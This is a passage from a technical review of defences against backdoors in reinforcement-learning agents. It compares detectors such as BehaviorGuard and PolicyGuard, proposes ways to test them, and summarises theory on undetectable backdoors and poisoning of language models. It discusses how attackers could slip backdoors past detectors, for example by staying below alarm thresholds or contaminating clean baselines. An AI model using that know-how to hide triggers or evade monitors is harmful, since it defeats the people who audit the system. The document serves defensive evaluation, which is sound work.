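All three detectors need a sample of clean play, and it matters which agent produced it. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor changes an agent's action probabilities even when no trigger is present, and they show different drift scores for agents with a backdoor and agents without one. A defender would need clean play from an agent without a backdoor to use that difference, but the defender they describe has only the suspect agent. If the baseline comes from that agent, it already includes any permanent effect of the backdoor, so the effect cancels out. BehaviorGuard can still compare triggered play with untriggered play, but that comparison could not find a dormant backdoor.

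Guo and Huang are also ambiguous about which agents' play the model was built from. In their introduction, they describe a model built from the suspect agent's own clean play, but in their experimental section they state that the agents they tested were not the ones used to train the model. If the model was built from other agents' play, a harmless difference in playing style could raise the variance.

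Another approach is to learn what distinguishes backdoored agents in general. *Plan2Cleanse* describes a 2023 method that trains a classifier on labelled agents with and without backdoors, then estimates the probability that a new agent has one. Vyas and colleagues (2024) note that the LavaWorld challenge in the TrojAI programme used 300 agents for this purpose, which they consider beyond most users' resources.

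The clean sample may also contain triggers, for instance if a malicious simulator inserts them on 0.3% of steps. A simple calculation suggests that the three methods would cope differently:

- For the neuron limits, the contamination would move an upper limit from the 98th to at most about the 98.3rd percentile of clean activity. The detector would hardly change.
- For the two-action agent in the BehaviorGuard example, adding 0.3% of steps with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) would raise the standard deviation from 0.100 to 0.102. A triggered step would then score about 15 instead of 16.
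- PolicyGuard could be more exposed. Its 20,000 episodes contain up to 4 million steps, of which 12,000 would be triggered. In a Gaussian process, variance falls wherever there are enough similar examples, so the model could learn that the backdoor is normal. It might escape this if none of its limited number of reference points end up near the triggered steps.

Nobody has reported these tests for the three detectors, but the first two at least look less fragile than the projection filter.

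### Harmless surprises and late alarms

Most unusual events are not caused by attacks. A new opponent, a worn motor or an unfamiliar room can change both what an agent observes and how it acts. In the two-action example, an emergency that requires a left turn would give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and a score of 16, the same as a trigger would. If the emergency lasted more than five steps, BehaviorGuard would replace good actions with actions from its list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require recalibration.

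The published false positive rates don't measure this problem, because the clean test episodes came from the same environments as the clean training data. Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard with random noise added to the observations. It tolerated noise up to a magnitude of 0.2, but detection became much worse above that, especially in the two-player contests. Guo and Huang note that nobody has checked whether the variance is still a reliable signal with real sensors. The most informative test would put an agent with no backdoor in unusual but harmless situations, such as a new arrangement of lava that is not the trigger.

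An alarm also has to arrive in time to be useful. The 2024 detector classifies episodes, and its test data contain only about three samples for each episode with a trigger. If each sample is one step with the cross in view, the agent has about three steps before it walks into the lava. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human operator after an alarm, but few people could take over that quickly. They also don't report how often the alarm came before the agent was in the lava.

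Breakout is an easy test for a defence that reacts late. BehaviorGuard reacts only after five suspicious steps. In an Atari game with four frames per step, that takes a third of a second, and a triggered Breakout agent usually takes more than 20 steps to lose a life. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second, driven by an agent that makes ten decisions per second, would cover 15 metres in five steps.

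PolicyGuard can check each action before the agent carries it out. Guo and Huang found that triggered agents needed at least seven bad steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the two-player contests, so detection within the first four steps would leave time to intervene. Against the inception attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10%. Those rates are more useful in a game, where there are several chances to detect the attack, than for a robot that can cause an accident with its first wrong movement. PolicyGuard also detects attacks without responding to them. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action, which assumes that one exists. A robot arm can often stop safely, but a car on a motorway or a walking robot in mid-stride may not be able to.

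## How to test a defence beyond the standard patch

Most published results for a defence come from attacks its developers chose, so a good average is weak evidence of how it handles the triggers they left out. A reviewer can learn more by listing the defence's assumptions and violating them one at a time, then adding controls, measuring false alarms and overhead, and finally running an adaptive attack, in which an attacker designs a backdoor against the defence. The easier steps come first because a defence that fails one of them may not be worth testing with an adaptive attack.

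### List the assumptions

Every defence assumes something about the trigger or its effects, about how the attacker planted the backdoor, and about what the defender can see. The last column of the table names a test that breaks one of these assumptions.

| Defence | Trigger or behaviour it relies on | Planting or access it relies on | Test that breaks an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection filter | Trigger outside the safe subspace | Many independent clean observations | Missing brick in Breakout |
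| Neural Cleanse | Fixed pattern that forces one action | The network's weights | Untargeted patch, or the lava cross |
| BIRD | Pattern that a search can reconstruct | Abnormal training rewards, value network | Same patch with bounded rewards |
| BehaviorGuard | Misbehaviour on at least five steps in a row | Action probabilities, clean play in similar conditions | Trigger on isolated steps |
| PolicyGuard | Triggered steps unlike clean ones | 20,000 clean episodes | Rare but ordinary-looking scene |

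Papers tend to be clearer about the access a defence needs than about its assumptions on triggers. Guo and Huang list the need for a clean environment among PolicyGuard's limitations, but they state their theorem's assumption about triggered steps only in the appendix. A reviewer may have to work out such assumptions from the method.

The label "trigger-agnostic" needs the same scrutiny. BehaviorGuard's list of assumptions is different from a filter's, but not necessarily shorter.

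The clearest sign of a flawed test is a trigger built to fit the defence, as in the main experiment of ORAN-DEFEND.

### Break one assumption at a time

The tester should start from an attack that the defence handles well and change one thing. If the trigger and the planting method both change, the tester can't tell which change caused a failure.

This also saves training time. Suppose a tester has five triggers, four planting methods and three games, and wants three agents for each setting. Testing every combination takes 180 agents. Starting from one combination and changing only the trigger or only the planting method takes 8 settings per game, or 72 agents. At nine hours of training per agent, that is 648 hours instead of 1,620. The smaller design misses failures that occur only when certain triggers and planting methods are combined, so one or two likely combinations are worth adding,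 such as a missing brick planted by editing the weights.

Before applying the defence, the tester has to confirm that each backdoor works. In most training runs in Randomized LavaWorld, the agent never learned the backdoor well, so a tester who skipped this check could conclude that a useless defence had stopped most of the attacks.

Ashcraft and colleagues avoided this problem in their simpler LavaWorld grid. They usually stopped training a backdoored agent only when it succeeded in more than 98% of clean episodes and did what the attacker wanted in more than 95% of triggered ones. Training took at most 5 million frames, about a sixteenth of the frames used to train a patched Atari agent. They could therefore examine 60 honest and 60 backdoored agents with one network design, and 59 of each with another. The trigger varied between agents but was always out-of-distribution, so the grid tests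 only some of the assumptions in the table.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of games. Playing 1,000 games with a single agent gives a precise result for that agent but does not show how well the defence works on others. Guo and Huang trained three backdoored agents for each patch size. A defence that works on all three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, because a defence with that rate would work on all three about 5% of the time. If it works on 60 out of 60, the lower limit rises to 95%.

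### Keep some trigger types out of the tuning

Most defences require someone to choose thresholds. A developer who chooses them by looking at triggered games, as Vyas and colleagues did for their neuron detector, uses information that a customer lacks.

A milder case appears in the supplement to BehaviorGuard. Yu and colleagues tried four values of one threshold, from the 95th to the 99.5th percentile, in each Atari game. In all four games, the score in their main comparison equals the best of the four results. For Breakout, the best result comes from the 97th percentile, although their description of the method uses the 95th. The choice hardly matters here, since the Breakout score is 517.8 at the 97th percentile and 508.9 at the 95th, with mitigation rates of 1.18 and 1.15. With a defence more sensitive to its threshold, reporting the best of several settings could make a mediocre result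 look good.

To test a defence beyond the standard patch, the tester can tune it on some types of trigger and test it on others. If the tester instead divides triggered games at random into a tuning half and a test half, both contain the same patch, and the test only shows that the defence can detect a patch it was tuned on. Testing on new agents, as Guo and Huang did, is stricter but still does not show how well a detector works on a new type of trigger.

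With five trigger types, the tester can tune the defence on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each type has been held out. The report should include the worst result as well as the average. If a defence has mitigation rates of 0.95 on four types and 0.10 on the fifth, it averages 0.78, but an attacker who has read the results will use the fifth.

### Add honest agents and harmless surprises

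Testing a detector only on backdoored agents in games that contain the trigger cannot show whether it responds to the backdoor or just to an unfamiliar scene, so the test also needs other combinations of agent and game.

| Agent | Situation | What an alarm would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Trigger present | Correct detection |
| Backdoored | Near miss, such as four of the five lava squares of the cross | Response to something broader than the trigger |
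| Honest | Trigger present | Response to the scene, not to a backdoor |
| Honest | Rare but harmless event | False alarm that ordinary clean games would not reveal |

Suppose a detector flags 92% of episodes in which a backdoored agent meets the lava cross, and 85% of episodes in which an agent without the backdoor meets it. Only 7 of the 92 percentage points are evidence that the detector is responding to the backdoor.

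Tests with near misses also need to record what the agent does, because some backdoored agents respond to near misses too, as in Colorful Memory. An alarm at a near miss is correct if the agent misbehaves and false if it plays normally.

The tester can use a stronger or weaker opponent, or a Breakout wall with a different brick missing, as harmless surprises. They should choose these events before looking at the detector's scores, so that they aren't tempted to leave out the ones it handles badly. If the defence changes actions, the return of an agent without a backdoor in these situations matters more than the number of alarms.

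### Count the alarms and the costs

The neuron detector in LavaWorld caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Suppose that in use, one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger. Over 100,000 episodes, the detector would raise these alarms:

```
correct:     100 triggered × 0.92  =     92
false:    99,900 clean     × 0.03  =  2,997

share of alarms that are real  =  92 / (92 + 2,997)  ≈  3%
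```

The share depends heavily on how often the trigger appears:

| Triggered episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

A test with equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes corresponds to the first row. After deployment, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears, so the defender cannot measure that rate in advance and should look at several rows.

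Whether a 3% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. The detector would raise about 31 alarms per 1,000 episodes. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, finding each real trigger takes roughly two and a half hours. This might be reasonable for a valuable system, since one confirmed case is enough to withdraw the agent. If each alarm stops a robot, the customer will probably switch the detector off.

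If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. A tester would need about 3,300 clean episodes without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%. Requiring two detectors to agree could achieve a similar improvement. If each had a 92% detection rate and a 3% false positive rate, and they erred independently, both would catch 85% of triggers, and 48% of their joint alarms would be real. But a harmless surprise is likely to set off both detectors, so their errors would probably not be independent.

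A defence can also reduce clean performance, require data and time for calibration, and delay each step. Guo and Huang report that PolicyGuard takes about 9% less time than SHINE to check a step. That figure excludes the clean play needed to build the model, which may be the larger burden for a customer with a real robot.

An evaluation should report results for each game and setting alongside the averages. In Space Invaders, the agent defended by BehaviorGuard scored 783.2 with a 3 by 3 patch, 682.1 with a 4 by 4 patch and 651.8 with a 5 by 5 patch, and the mitigation rate fell from 1.10 to 0.89. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the defence's performance as stable across patch sizes. This fall is larger than the one from ordinary attacks to the moving patch, even though all three patch sizes share the same convenient properties, so a small difference between two trigger types may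 have little to do with the triggers.

### Let the attacker see the defence

All the tests so far use attacks designed without the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and looks for a backdoor the defence misses. Testing against adaptive attacks can change the result greatly, as it did for defences against adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven relied mainly on making the network's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, so standard attacks failed even though the examples still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

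Of the two newest defences for agents, only PolicyGuard has been tested against adaptive attackers. Guo and Huang's main test used a pair of two-player games, You Shall Not Pass and a race between humanoid robots. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor whose behaviour the detector would classify as normal. The backdoor failed when the attacker poisoned 40% or less of the training data, although the ordinary attack works at 20%. Above 40%, the backdoor began to work, but the agent's clean performance fell considerably and the detector's uncertainty rose well above its normal level.

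This is encouraging, but it covers one attack strategy in two multi-agent games. Guo and Huang also made the attacker's task harder than necessary by requiring the planted behaviour to look as normal as a typical clean step. A real attacker only has to stay below the alarm threshold. At PolicyGuard's false positive rate of about 10%, that threshold is above about 90% of clean steps, so planted behaviour could look a good deal less normal than a typical clean step without raising an alarm.

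The failure at 40% and below is also hard to interpret, because it reflects the attack more than the detector. For adversarial examples, Athalye and colleagues suggested checking that attacks succeed more often when given more freedom, as they should, and always succeed when given unlimited freedom. For PolicyGuard, the tester could relax the uncertainty requirement in stages until the backdoor works at the ordinary poisoning rate, then report how many triggered steps the detector catches.

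PolicyGuard's appendix reports a smaller test on Breakout, in which the attacker chose the trigger to minimise the detector's uncertainty. The AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary patch. Guo and Huang updated the detector after the attacker had chosen the trigger, and they suspect the trigger was fitted too closely to the earlier version. An attacker who prepared for several possible versions of the detector would be a harder test.

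BehaviorGuard has not been tested against attackers who deliberately minimise its drift score. Yu and colleagues leave that to future work, so all of its mitigation rates come from attackers who ignored the defence. People other than a defence's developers should also attack it, since the developers have little reason to keep trying after their first attempts fail. A report of such a test should state what the attacker knew, how many attempts they made, and the clean performance, attack success and detection rate of the best backdoor they found.

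### What theory says about finding backdoors

An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but if the tested attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A proof could settle the question for all attackers, but the available proofs concern classifiers, and the most general ones favour the attacker.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results. Both assume that the defender has realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

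- If the defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that the defender cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ.
- For two simple learning methods, the backdoor stays hidden even if the defender has the complete network and the training data.

The first result probably extends to many agents, because a policy that receives one observation and chooses between two actions is a classifier. If so, no amount of testing before use could rule out every backdoor in such an agent. The second result does not cover the deep networks that play Atari games.

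A runtime detector has an advantage here, since it sees the trigger when the attacker uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
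4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the whole function. Without limits on computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − c × d × ε),

where c stands for a factor that stays within fixed limits. The number d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is: the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, d × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one answer in 1,000, d × ε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

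Rare triggers are therefore easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to find in ordinary testing. The defender trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and has them vote on the input in question. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the samples will probably miss it, and the vote will then differ from the suspect function's output on the trigger. The equivalent for an agent would be to train several copies on its clean play and compare their choices with its own. But a network with a million weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers, and even the lava cross probably appears by chance too often to qualify.

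The general strategy is also far too slow to use. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast strategy exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For functions as complex as general computer circuits, they proved that no fast strategy works against every attacker, again under cryptographic assumptions. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no fast detector can be reliable for all networks, though one might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

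For decision trees, a simple class of functions, the paper gives a defence that needs no learning. It counts the branches an input passes through before the tree gives an answer, because a rare exception has to sit deep in the tree. Like monitoring an agent's neurons, this examines how the answer was computed. But the paper also gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula with a single hidden exception in which every component receives ordinary-looking inputs, since each pattern of inputs reaches each component at least one time in eight. A detector that checks neurons one by one could miss a backdoor of this kind.

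These positive results are harder to extend to agents than the negative ones. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own, and Christiano and colleagues show that defence can become impossible if the choice isn't random. The defender's samples in the game are also independent, whereas an agent's actions influence what it sees next, and the game has no equivalent of a sequential trigger. However, an attacker who has to show the trigger for many steps gives the defender more chances than the single input in the game does.

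### When the attacker can only poison the data

The cryptographic results assume an attacker who can do more than add bad examples to the training data. In the October preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger rule cryptographically, because the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples, triggered and untriggered, can learn it by running the same training.

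Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules, one easy and one hard. The backdoored models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned to recognise its triggers with 85 to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, the level of chance.

A defender's main difficulty is getting examples, because someone who has just downloaded an agent has no labelled triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko's defender had to find likely triggers with an existing search method. When the trigger consisted of three to eight pieces of text that all had to be present, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten pieces, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

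The argument may apply to agents trained on poisoned rewards, but nobody has shown this, and the proof doesn't account for an agent partly determining its own training data. The argument does not apply to attacks like InfrectroRL, which writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The defender can treat every agent as suspect and apply a remedy that would make any backdoor harmless. Training a new agent in a trusted simulator does this, as does any filter that blocks the trigger without recognising it.

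Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a less demanding remedy, which adds random noise to each input before the classifier sees it. This works if the defender knows how far a triggered input can be from the original and uses slightly more noise than that. But an attacker who knows the amount or type of noise can choose a trigger that survives it, and the noise needed to stop a large trigger may ruin performance on clean inputs. In Breakout, for example, noise strong enough to hide a missing brick used as a trigger would also hide which bricks the ball has knocked out.

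Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of their backdoors survive any number of small gradient-based updates to the network. They also consider having the supplier prove that it carried out the training correctly. This proof would have to cover the data, the code and the random numbers used in training. It only suits a customer who specifies the training method and buys computing power, because a customer who pays for the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

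Christiano and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Goldwasser, Shafer and others that comes closer to general removal. The defender can only query the suspect function, and produces answers that are accurate on average whether or not a backdoor exists. The proofs cover nearly linear functions, nearly polynomial functions, and another class with a simple mathematical structure. An Atari policy is unlikely to belong to any of these classes, so researchers still need to test experimentally whether the idea works for agents. They only need to measure the agent's return before and after the remedy, with and without each type of trigger, so the defence doesn't have to raise an alarm.
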